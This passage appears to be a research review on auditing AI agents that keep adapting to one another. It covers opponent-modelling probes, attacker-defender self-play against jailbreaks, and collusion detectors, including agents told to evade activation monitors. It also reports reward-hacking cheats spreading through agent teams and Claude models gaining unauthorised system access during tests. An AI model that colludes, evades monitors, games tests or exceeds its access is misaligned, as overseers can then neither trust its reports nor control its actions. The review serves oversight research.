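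The result of 26 out of 29 probably makes the grouped features look better than they are. If a feature supposedly became more common during training, the researchers took the late extract from a passage where it was active and drew the early one at random. A judge who has read that imperial language increases can then pick the extract that mentions an emperor as the later one, and would usually be right even if such language had been equally common throughout training. When the researchers drew both extracts at random, feature-based hypotheses still raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, but it is unclear whether this average includes the grouped features.

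The other two counts are also hard to interpret. The paper lists three examples for single features and three for summaries, and all six have p-values above 0.05.

The researchers also prompted a model that had not trained on Diplomacy with descriptions and examples of ten of the behaviours. Its average score as France rose from 38.20 to 43.65. The paper reports ten games per condition and a p-value of 0.006, but the published means and spreads produce that value only with twenty games per condition. With ten, the p-value would be just above 0.05.

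A more useful observation for an auditor is that, in the successful run, a feature associated with ending a phase of the game correctly became more active from update 6, while the rewards of the two runs separated only at update 9. The researchers found this signal when they already knew which run had failed, and they had only one run of each kind, so it may not work as a warning in other runs.

Late in the successful run, the player sent more duplicate messages, which earned points. It also wrote more duplicate entries in its private diary, even though those earned none. An auditor who looked only for behaviour that the reward encouraged would have missed the diary entries.

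### Whether the Diplomacy opponents were learning

The paper does not name the model's opponents. The developer's model card, Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, appears to describe the successful run, because it lists the same base model, number of updates, games per update and main rewards. According to the card, the model played France against six copies of Grok-4-fast with frozen weights. The opponents could respond to France's messages within a game, but they learned nothing between games. So this was multi-agent play without co-adaptation, and it can't show how features would change if the other six players also trained.

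The card also shows that the average game grew from 117 turns to 221. This could affect the feature analysis, because some of its measures add up a feature's activity over a whole record, and a longer record gives every feature more chances to be active. About 60% of features were positively correlated with training. Yan and colleagues partly addressed the effect of length by using length-adjusted keyword counts, which closely followed the features' activity. Longer games are therefore unlikely to be the only reason imperial language increased.

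### What models encode about an opponent

An outside reader can't tell whether a player has worked out its opponent's strategy if the player doesn't write it down. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for information about the opponent's strategy in the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest of their three games, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that chose the first action with a fixed, hidden probability. The other two games were The Chameleon, in which one player pretends to know a secret word, and a card game based on poker.

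The researchers fitted linear probes to the activations just before the model chose its action. They also asked the model the same questions in words. In four of five tests, the probes identified the hidden fact more accurately than the model's answers did. The exception was the test involving the secret word, for which they used a cruder method than a trained probe.

Some of this accuracy could have come from the probes themselves. A linear predictor given only the information in the prompt was nearly as good at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past actions. But it was near chance at identifying which of two types the opponent was, so the models must have computed something useful for that task.

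The models made poor use of what they encoded. In the two-action game, the best reply to the strategy that the probe read from the activations would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. When the researchers added the probe's vectors to the activations, the model's choices moved in about 70% of trials towards those it made against an opponent who really had that strategy, where 50% is chance. In the poker game, the effect on gpt-oss 20B was no better than chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices more but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

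A probe can therefore decode an opponent's strategy from a model's activations even when intervening on the probe's direction has little effect on the model's choices. If further training with rewards for winning led the model to use this information, the same intervention could have a much stronger effect, even if the probe's accuracy didn't change.

Sobotka and colleagues also used the probes to test how the models responded to new evidence. Suppose an opponent is one of two types, which choose action A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. By Bayes' rule, each time the opponent plays A, the log-odds in favour of the first type should rise by log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. The researchers compared the changes given by Bayes' rule with those in the probe's log-odds. In Llama's early rounds, the probe's changes were about the right size. Later they became too small, and by round 10 of the two-action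 games the correlation between the ideal and observed changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

Neither the model's weights nor the opponent's strategy changed during these games, so something else caused the decline. If an opponent changed its strategy late in a game, these models would probably be slow to detect it. A probe could then correctly read an outdated belief, and an auditor who compared the reading with the opponent's real strategy would wrongly conclude that the probe was inaccurate.

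### Gains that depended on the opponent

Training can also improve a model's play without teaching it to predict its opponent well. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), language models play hide-and-seek, a version of matching pennies in which the seeker tries to match the opponent's action and the hider tries to avoid a match. A player gains 1 point for each round it wins and loses 1 for each round it loses, so scores over a 50-round match range from −50 to +50.

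One opponent, win-stay/lose-shift, repeats or switches its action depending on the result of the previous round. Another, ToM2, is a program that models how other players learn. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on recommended actions from recorded games, and separately tested the final checkpoint of a 600-update reinforcement learning run.

| Model | Opponent | Score as seeker | Score as hider |
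|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning | ToM2 | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| After fine-tuning | ToM2 | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| After fine-tuning | GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −14.7 |
| Final reinforcement learning checkpoint | Win-stay/lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Final reinforcement learning checkpoint | ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Final reinforcement learning checkpoint | GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The reinforcement learning checkpoint won about 88% of its rounds as seeker against the simplest opponent and just under a third as hider against GPT-5.4. The same weights can therefore look skilled or unskilled depending on the opponent. Without a matched checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, these scores can't show how much the training improved or worsened play against each opponent.

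The model did better against ToM2 after fine-tuning, but accurate prediction doesn't explain the gain. On six recorded games, a related version of the fine-tuned model estimated the probability of the opponent's next action with a mean squared error of 0.131. This was better than the original model's 0.168 but much worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by always answering 50%. In a game with two actions, a player only needs to know which action the opponent is more likely to take, so it can choose well even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

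GPT-5.4 had similar trouble working out what its opponent believed, but it could use that information when given it. When the prompt contained the opponent's actual belief about what GPT-5.4 would do next, the share of decisions matching the best reply rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. This test covered only 54 decisions in recorded games. Sobotka and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from putting beliefs in the prompt, but they used beliefs decoded from the model with probes, which were sometimes wrong.

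Xie and colleagues did not probe activations, but their results suggest that an auditor shouldn't infer from a higher win rate that a model has learned to represent its opponent's beliefs. If a probe finds no representation of those beliefs, the model may not have one.

### An attacker and a defender in one network

None of these opponents learned alongside the model. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to play both sides of a safety game, using a method called Self-RedTeam. The model rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the new version as the defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate classifier judges the exchange, and the attacker gains if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request.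 Both roles share weights, as in the scheme for planting and fixing bugs.

The researchers prove that if the game reached an equilibrium, the defender would answer every possible request safely, as judged by the reward model. They assume that a plain refusal gives the defender a score of zero. Since the defender could always refuse, its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If any request gave it a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to that request, so the game would not have been at equilibrium. Real training may never reach an equilibrium, and the trained models still gave some harmful answers.

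The researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B through self-play and another as a defender against a fixed set of attacks. Both also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general abilities. The table gives the share of adversarial requests that succeeded on four tests.

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
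| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that self-play improved safety overall by a further 17.33% compared with fixed attacks. The benefit was uneven, with none on DAN.

Training the defender alongside the attacker also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% under self-play. An auditor who had fitted a probe for harmful requests to early attacks would therefore have had to use it on new tactics as well as new weights.

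Liu and colleagues measured the models' answers and attacks, not their activations, and it isn't clear whether anyone else has examined the internals of these models. The defender could have become safer in at least two ways. It might have learned to recognise disguised requests that it previously represented as harmless, or it might have recognised them all along and become more likely to refuse them. In the second case, a probe for harmful requests trained before self-play could work as well as before, despite the large change in behaviour. Running that probe on the defender before and after self-play, with the same stored attacks, would be a first step towards distinguishing these explanations.

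### Probes for collusion

Agents that train together may also learn to cooperate against the people overseeing them. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark in which some language models in a group collude. The researchers trained probes on the activations of agents in committee discussions, then combined the agents' probe scores into one score for the group.

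The researchers applied these detectors, without retraining, to blackjack games in which card-counting players passed hidden signals in public. The best method for each of four open models reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples of the probes' training data, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

These agents colluded because researchers had told them to. The detectors transferred only partly to environments where collusion arose without instructions. Uninstructed collusion is also harder to detect by reading transcripts. In one of these environments, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

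Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, pointed out that every colluder in the NARCBench training data had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. To test this, they ran committee discussions among copies of Qwen3-14B and added a control group of refusers. These agents received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to take part, and they refused in private. A probe that detects the decision to collude should give refusers low scores.

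They tested four detectors:

- a probe trained in the same way as NARCBench's, on colluders and honest agents;
- a reconstruction of AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal;
- a probe that had refusers among its honest examples;
- a "decision probe", trained on agents that all received the same prompt and chose for themselves whether to collude.

The table shows how well each one separated individual colluders from other agents, measured by AUC.

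| Detector | Agents without the instruction | Refusers | Refusers, with the instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench method | Close to 1 in the original benchmark | 0.46 | – |
| AcMAS reconstruction | 0.93 | 0.57 | – |
| Probe trained with refusers | – | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Decision probe | – | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The NARCBench method did no better than chance at distinguishing agents that colluded from agents that refused. The AcMAS reconstruction flagged 88% of the agents that colluded and 85% of those that refused. Both mostly detected which agents had received the instruction to collude.

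The probe trained with refusers may have seemed to solve the problem only because it had learned to detect the refusal note. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman ran the agents' messages through the model again without the instruction, the note or the private messages, and the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Some of this drop may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar inputs. The AUC fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80 in a code-review task and with two other models.

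The decision probe's training examples all contained the instruction, so the probe couldn't use it to tell them apart. It kept more of its accuracy without the instruction, which suggests that the activations contain some information about the decision itself. It was still a weak monitor. At a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of honest groups, the best version caught 45% of attempts before the committee voted.

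The first two detectors failed because they measured something real but were given the wrong label. The probe in the Cat & Dog game had much the same problem, since it was labelled "Bob will guess cat" but detected the light. If further training taught agents to refuse instructions to collude, a detector of this kind would keep flagging them even though they had become safer.

### A frozen collusion probe after fine-tuning

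Mohsin and Rahman also tested their probes on models with changed weights. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, leaving out the instruction, and another on honest agents' replies. The first copy pursued the collusive goal even though its prompt did not mention collusion. They then took two of the earlier probes, trained only on instructed agents, and ran them on both copies without refitting the probes.

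The probe trained with refusers separated the colluding copies from the honest ones with an AUC of 0.995, and the decision probe reached 0.928. Both probes therefore transferred to a network that acquired its goal through training.

The alarm thresholds transferred less well. At the threshold originally set for 1% false alarms, the first probe flagged every group with colluding copies but also 21% of groups with honest copies. The decision probe flagged no honest groups but caught only 14% of the colluding ones. Tsatsos found a similar failure when new prompts shifted the scores of a probe for harmful requests. A probe may still rank agents correctly after training but be unusable as an alarm until someone resets its threshold.

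This is one of the closest tests of a frozen safety probe on language models that work in groups, but it used only ten scenarios, and the colluding copy learned from fixed text rather than from other agents. The probe might also have detected the colluders' writing style rather than their goal.

In a separate experiment with instructed agents, Mohsin and Rahman removed the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. The share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%, compared with 43% when a random direction was removed. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The direction therefore contributed to collusion but was not enough to cause it. Mohsin and Rahman don't report the same intervention on the fine-tuned copies, so we don't know whether the direction still contributed to collusion after training.

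Agents can also adapt to the probe that monitors them. Telling colluding agents that a monitor read their activations, and asking them to evade it, cut the share of attempts the probe caught from 87% to 55%. Most of the loss came from a general fall in the probe's scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it. This experiment changed only the agents' prompts, and agents trained against the probe might evade it more thoroughly.

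### Cheating that spreads without new weights

A group's behaviour can change greatly even if nobody trains its members. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems with one wrong test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to work around the test and to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time.

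Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier code. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled "accepted", 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of agents with the same weights that saw only honest work.

In these live teams, the problems on which a cheat had already appeared may have been easier to cheat on. Vaid controlled for this by planting cheats and changing one thing at a time. Planting one accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably so high because the agents were told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves.

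Agents evidently took the label "accepted" partly as permission. They also learned from the cheat how to pass a test that honest code could not, which would explain why many copied it after a rejection. But Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

Further experiments indicate that the change was mostly in the agents' context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had no cheat in the record. A change in the weights would have persisted after the conversation ended, but when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

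An agent's behaviour could depend on its position in a group. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An auditor who examined one of these agents alone might have correctly found that a feature for cheating was rarely active, but this finding would have poorly predicted the behaviour of the agent's copies elsewhere in the network.

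A frozen probe might track such changes, since the network stays the same. In a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, Vaid fitted a direction that represented permission to cheat, scaled so that agents working alone averaged 0 and agents with explicit permission averaged 1. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so the label's effect on the activations is uncertain. Vaid doesn't report testing whether altering this direction reduced cheating.

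If developers later trained agents on work that the system had accepted, the cheating could pass from the agents' context into their weights. Vaid leaves open whether the cheating would then persist.

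## How to audit agents that keep adapting to one another

Cheating spread among the agents in Vaid's teams through what they read, while Liu and colleagues' defender became safer because its weights changed. Co-adapting agents can change in both ways at once, and testing several checkpoints against several opponents can separate the two kinds of change.

Researchers already use most parts of such an audit. McGrath and colleagues ran every AlphaZero checkpoint on the same positions, Bush and colleagues compared their interventions with random vectors, and KataGo's attackers trained again after each defence. The audit proposed here would combine these tests in one table, use the same frozen probe throughout, and give the result an expiry date.

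### A table of checkpoints and opponents

Each row of the table is a checkpoint of the audited agent, starting with the one in which the auditor made the finding. The columns are the conditions of the test:

- **Stored situations:** inputs that the auditor recorded at the first audit and runs through every later checkpoint.
- **Archived opponents:** saved agents from earlier in training, the same ones in every row.
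- **Current opponents:** the agents that the audited agent is training against at that checkpoint.
- **Newly trained opponents:** agents that have just trained to beat that particular checkpoint. In a cooperative game, partners from separate training runs take their place.

Only the stored situations give every checkpoint identical inputs. An archived opponent doesn't change, but the games against it change once the audited agent plays differently. The archived column is still worth filling because it can reveal a failure that current opponents no longer provoke. Cliff and Miller tested evolved agents against their ancestors for the same reason.

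The auditor runs three tests in each cell. The first is to apply the frozen probe with its original threshold. The second is to fit a new probe to labelled episodes from that cell and test it on held-out episodes. The third is to add the original vector to the activations and count how often the agent's behaviour changes as predicted, compared with adding random vectors of the same length. If the new probe has a different direction, the auditor repeats the third test with that direction.

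| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Intervention | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The finding still holds | Keep the probe |
| Fails | Works | Works with the new direction | The concept has moved | Replace the probe |
| Fails | Fails | No effect | The concept is gone, or the network codes it differently | Try other layers and non-linear probes |
| Works | Works | No effect | The agent may no longer use what the probe reads | Treat the probe as an indicator only, and check it more often |
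| Fails | Fails | Works with the old direction | The activations affect behaviour, but the probes can't read the concept | Keep the vector, but don't monitor with the probe |
| Works | Fails | Any | The new probe probably had too little data | Collect more labels |

These explanations are provisional. Before concluding that a concept has moved, the auditor should check whether the frozen probe still ranks cases correctly. If it does, only the threshold needs to change, as with Mohsin and Rahman's probes on fine-tuned agents. An intervention can also have no effect because the vector was too short or because another part of the network compensated. Trying several vector lengths helps with the first problem but not the second, so finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding a clear one.

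A probe can also work in every cell and still be mislabelled, because it may detect a suspicious context rather than the behaviour itself. For language models, the test episodes should therefore include agents that are in the same context but don't show the behaviour, such as Mohsin and Rahman's refusers.

### Reading the table as a whole

The three rows below use invented numbers for a probe that predicts attacks. Each row gives the frozen probe's accuracy before the slash and the refitted probe's after it. Half of the test cases are attacks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

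| Checkpoint | Stored situations | Archived opponents | Current opponents | Newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (first audit) | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 72 / 89 |
| B | 90 / 90 | 89 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 73 / 88 |
| C | 78 / 90 | 77 / 89 | 52 / 54 | 51 / 53 |

In row A, the weights are those of the original audit, so the frozen probe's poor performance against the newly trained opponent must come from the new situations. In the first column, the inputs are identical, so the fall from 90% to 78% between rows B and C comes from the new weights. A refitted probe reaches 90%, so the network still encodes the concept, but differently.

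At checkpoint C, neither probe works in games against current opponents, but the refitted one works on stored situations. The agent therefore still represents planned attacks in some positions. Against its current opponents, it may decide to attack in another way. An auditor who had tested only checkpoint C against its current opponents would have seen both probes fail and might have concluded that the agent had stopped planning attacks.

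Row B looks safe, but the interventions could change that conclusion. Suppose adding the vector had made the agent attack in 60% of stored situations at A but only 12% at B, and adding random vectors had made it attack in 10% at both. The agent at B would then be deciding without the quantity the probe reads, and the probe's unchanged accuracy would have hidden this difference.

### How many episodes the table needs

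A smaller sample makes each cell cheaper but may miss a real change. To compare accuracy in two cells, the number of independent episodes needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and 0.84 to 80% power, which means detecting a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196. About 200 episodes per cell are enough, and a table of five checkpoints and four columns needs about 4,000.

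One of the 20 cells serves as the baseline, which leaves 19 comparisons. Even if nothing had changed, testing each at the 5% level would flag about one as changed on average. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 19, which nearly doubles the sample size needed.

| Fall in accuracy | Episodes per cell | 20 cells | 20 cells, corrected for 19 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 60 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
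| 90% to 80% | 200 | 4,000 | 7,400 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 14,000 | 26,000 |

Missing one real failure in five may be unacceptable in a safety audit. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with 95% power takes about 325 episodes per cell, before any correction for multiple tests.

The episodes have to be independent, so successive moves in one game can't be counted as separate episodes. If an auditor takes m positions from each game and the probe's errors within a game have a correlation of r, each position counts as 1 / (1 + (m − 1)r) of an independent one. With 20 positions per game and a correlation of 0.5, 4,000 positions from 200 games provide about as much information as 380 independent ones.

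An auditor needs fewer cases with stored situations because the two checkpoints can be compared case by case. If only the old checkpoint is right in 14% of cases and only the new one is right in 4%, about 140 cases are enough to detect the same ten-point fall.

Each intervention test also needs two more runs of every episode, one with the vector and one with a random vector, so 4,000 episodes become 12,000 runs. The refitted probe needs its own training data. If a probe fitted to 160 episodes fails, the cause may be too little data. Fitting another probe to 160 episodes from the original checkpoint would show what accuracy to expect from that amount.

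Rare behaviour takes the most games to study. If an agent deceives its partner in 1% of games, a probe that always outputs "no" is 99% accurate, so the auditor has to measure the share of deceptions the probe detects. Collecting 200 deceptions takes about 20,000 games per cell, or 400,000 for the table. An auditor can reduce the number of games by building situations that make deception more likely, but then has to show that the agent behaves in them as it does elsewhere.

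Small samples have already been a problem in safety reviews. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on whether its models could automate research. METR found that a survey about how the models were used provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

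The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists large enough samples and enough statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound, but gives no numbers for either.

### Choosing opponents and partners

Even a modest population contains too many combinations to test them all. The 30 Capture the Flag agents form 435 pairs, and testing each pair for 200 episodes would take 87,000 episodes. The agents played two against two, which allows 82,215 matchups of four different agents.

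A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often a finding fails. If 59 randomly chosen pairs all pass, and the test in each pair is reliable, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of pairs would fail. But with 435 pairs, that could still mean about 21 failures, and a random sample provides little information about the worst of them.

An auditor could use the rest of the budget to look for bad cases, for example by grouping agents by their results against a fixed set of opponents and sampling from every group, including small ones. Agents with similar results may still work differently, as the Core War programs did, so grouping by results can't replace random sampling. Where agents copy one another's weights, the auditor can use a record of the copying to avoid counting near-identical networks as separate evidence.

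An audit that uses newly trained opponents needs several separate training runs. A thousand games against one attacker can show precisely how well the probe works against that attacker, but very little about how it would work against another. Two of KataGo's attackers started from the same checkpoint and found different tricks. Five attackers from separate training runs, with 40 games each, would therefore be more informative than one attacker with 200 games, although training them takes more compute.

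The auditor should hold out whole opponents when fitting the probe, not just some of their games, so that the probe can't score well by detecting those opponents' habits.

Agents with identical weights may also need separate cells if their behaviour depends on their neighbours, as it does in Vaid's networks. An auditor should then sample positions in the network as well as models.

### When to repeat the audit

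In an ordinary release, a developer trains a model, audits it and then leaves its weights alone for a while. In a co-adapting population, the agents keep changing, and repeating the full table of tests after every update would take too many resources. The auditor needs a quick test that can run often and a rule for when to run the full set.

The EU code has a similar two-level structure. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute or stage of development. They carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and again if they have reason to think that their case for its safety no longer holds. The examples in the Future of Life Institute's copy include:

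- further training, new tools or more computing power during use;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss with that model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the original tests don't reflect real conditions.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. A signatory also sends an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update for a model that has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

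The first exemption fits co-adaptation badly. If a model's weights stay fixed while its partners train, its own capabilities may stay the same, but a finding about it can still fail, as the invented table shows. The code lists collusion, conflict and interactions with other AI systems among the sources of risk, so a developer could reasonably treat new partners as a material change, although the text doesn't explicitly require it.

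For a population in training, the stored situations make a natural light test. They need no new opponents, and where the labels depend only on the situation, no new labels either. At 200 situations per checkpoint, the test costs a twentieth of the full table. These events would then trigger the full one:

- The frozen probe's scores on stored situations shift by more than sampling noise.
- The agent's results against archived opponents change sharply.
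- A new opponent beats the agent by a method that nobody has seen before.
- Developers alter the network's design, its rewards or its memory, or copy another agent's weights into it.
- The agent starts to play with partners from outside its training population.

This proposed list is incomplete. An agent can stop using a representation, as at checkpoint B, without any of these events occurring, so some full audits have to run on a schedule.

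### How long to rely on a finding

It would be better to base that schedule on the number of updates and changes of opponent than on calendar dates, because one laboratory may make a few hundred updates in six months and another a million. Zhao and colleagues' dictionary degraded little over 250 steps, while McCann's was useless by the end of a long training run. It would also be better to base the limit on how quickly the finding has decayed so far.

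Suppose an auditor needs a probe to be at least 85% accurate. It now scores 91%, and its largest fall over any 1,000 updates was three points. Two falls of that size would bring it to 85%, so the finding should expire after 2,000 updates at most. The auditor should also allow for sampling error, which is about four points either way with 200 episodes. That would use up more than half of the six-point margin, so a larger sample would let the auditor rely on the probe for longer.

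The calculation assumes that the probe will not decay faster than before, but a new opponent could easily make it do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of mid-July, lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months. An expiry date is therefore an upper limit, and a finding should expire early if any of the triggers occurs.

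Developers can also state in advance what would invalidate a finding. The EU code requires signatories to list in their reports the foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold. An earlier example is Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope.

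US rules for medical devices go further. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, the maker of a device that uses machine learning can submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks it expects. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

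A laboratory could write a similar plan for a population of agents. The plan might allow up to 2,000 updates against opponents from a named archive, as long as the frozen probe stays above 85% on stored situations. This works for changes that someone can describe beforehand. It would not cover strategies that the opponents discover for themselves, and those strategies are the main reason to audit co-adapting agents separately.

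Finally, once developers reward or select agents for scoring well on a measure, a good score is no longer independent evidence, because training may have raised the score without improving what it was meant to measure.

### What auditors do now

Current audits of language models are broader than this table and much less detailed about internals. The closest in purpose is a review by three METR researchers of Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate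 for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That doubt is about sensitivity, which the sample-size calculation also addresses. A test that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem large enough to matter. In the table, the auditor can check this by including agents deliberately trained to misbehave and counting how many the probe catches.

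For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic argues, in part, that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Much like reusing a frozen probe, this argument applies a finding from one network to the next, and it needs the same kind of check. Anthropic also acknowledges that some misalignment might appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than it expects. Such misalignment would show up in the table as a failure in only one column.

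Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the report accompanying the model's release) uses internal measurements to compare evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, across models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

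The comparison covers four models, not successive checkpoints of one training run, and each model's figure comes from its own transcripts. A rise could reflect new weights, different conversations or both, and running all four models on the same stored transcripts would help separate these effects. cheema also objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Suppressing the relevant activations and measuring the resulting behaviour, which corresponds to the third test in each cell, would address that objection.

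Access and time limit what outside auditors can do. The EU code says that evaluation teams should have access to activations where appropriate, and suggests that at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible. That may be enough to judge what a model can do, but it would not be enough to fill a table that requires new opponents, new labels and changes to activations.

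The models also keep changing while auditors write. When METR (2026) published its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, they were almost seven weeks old and described an early snapshot. The gap was nearly four months for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a delay matters more for agents that are still training against one another than for a fixed model, because the conclusion may describe networks that no longer exist.

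### Periodic audits or continuous monitoring

Periodic audits with broad behavioural tests may be enough when the weights are fixed and the model meets a limited range of partners. They can also catch problems for which nobody has built a probe. METR took this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with a one-month assessment window. Frequent audits take safety researchers away from other work, and each may largely repeat the previous one's results. If a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, as Jurkovic and colleagues mainly argued, knowing its internals exactly is also less urgent.

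Behavioural searches can be very large. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

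The same episode also supports continuous monitoring. One of the four incidents took place in January but came to light only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another delay, an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. A population that adapts every day could change many times during delays this long.

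Behavioural tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent never betrays its partner in 300 test games, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its betrayal rate is below about 1%. That would still allow up to about 10,000 betrayals in a million games. An opponent that learns to provoke betrayal could make it common even if the agent's weights don't change.

Running a linear probe on every game takes almost no compute, but a laboratory can't tell from the readings alone whether the probe is still valid. Checking this requires labels and interventions, which account for most of the resources listed in the table. Without these checks, a laboratory could monitor every game with a probe that stopped working months ago.

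Giving evaluators closer access would shorten the delays. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Evaluators with this access could in principle test checkpoints during training, when there is still time to change the opponents or stop the run.

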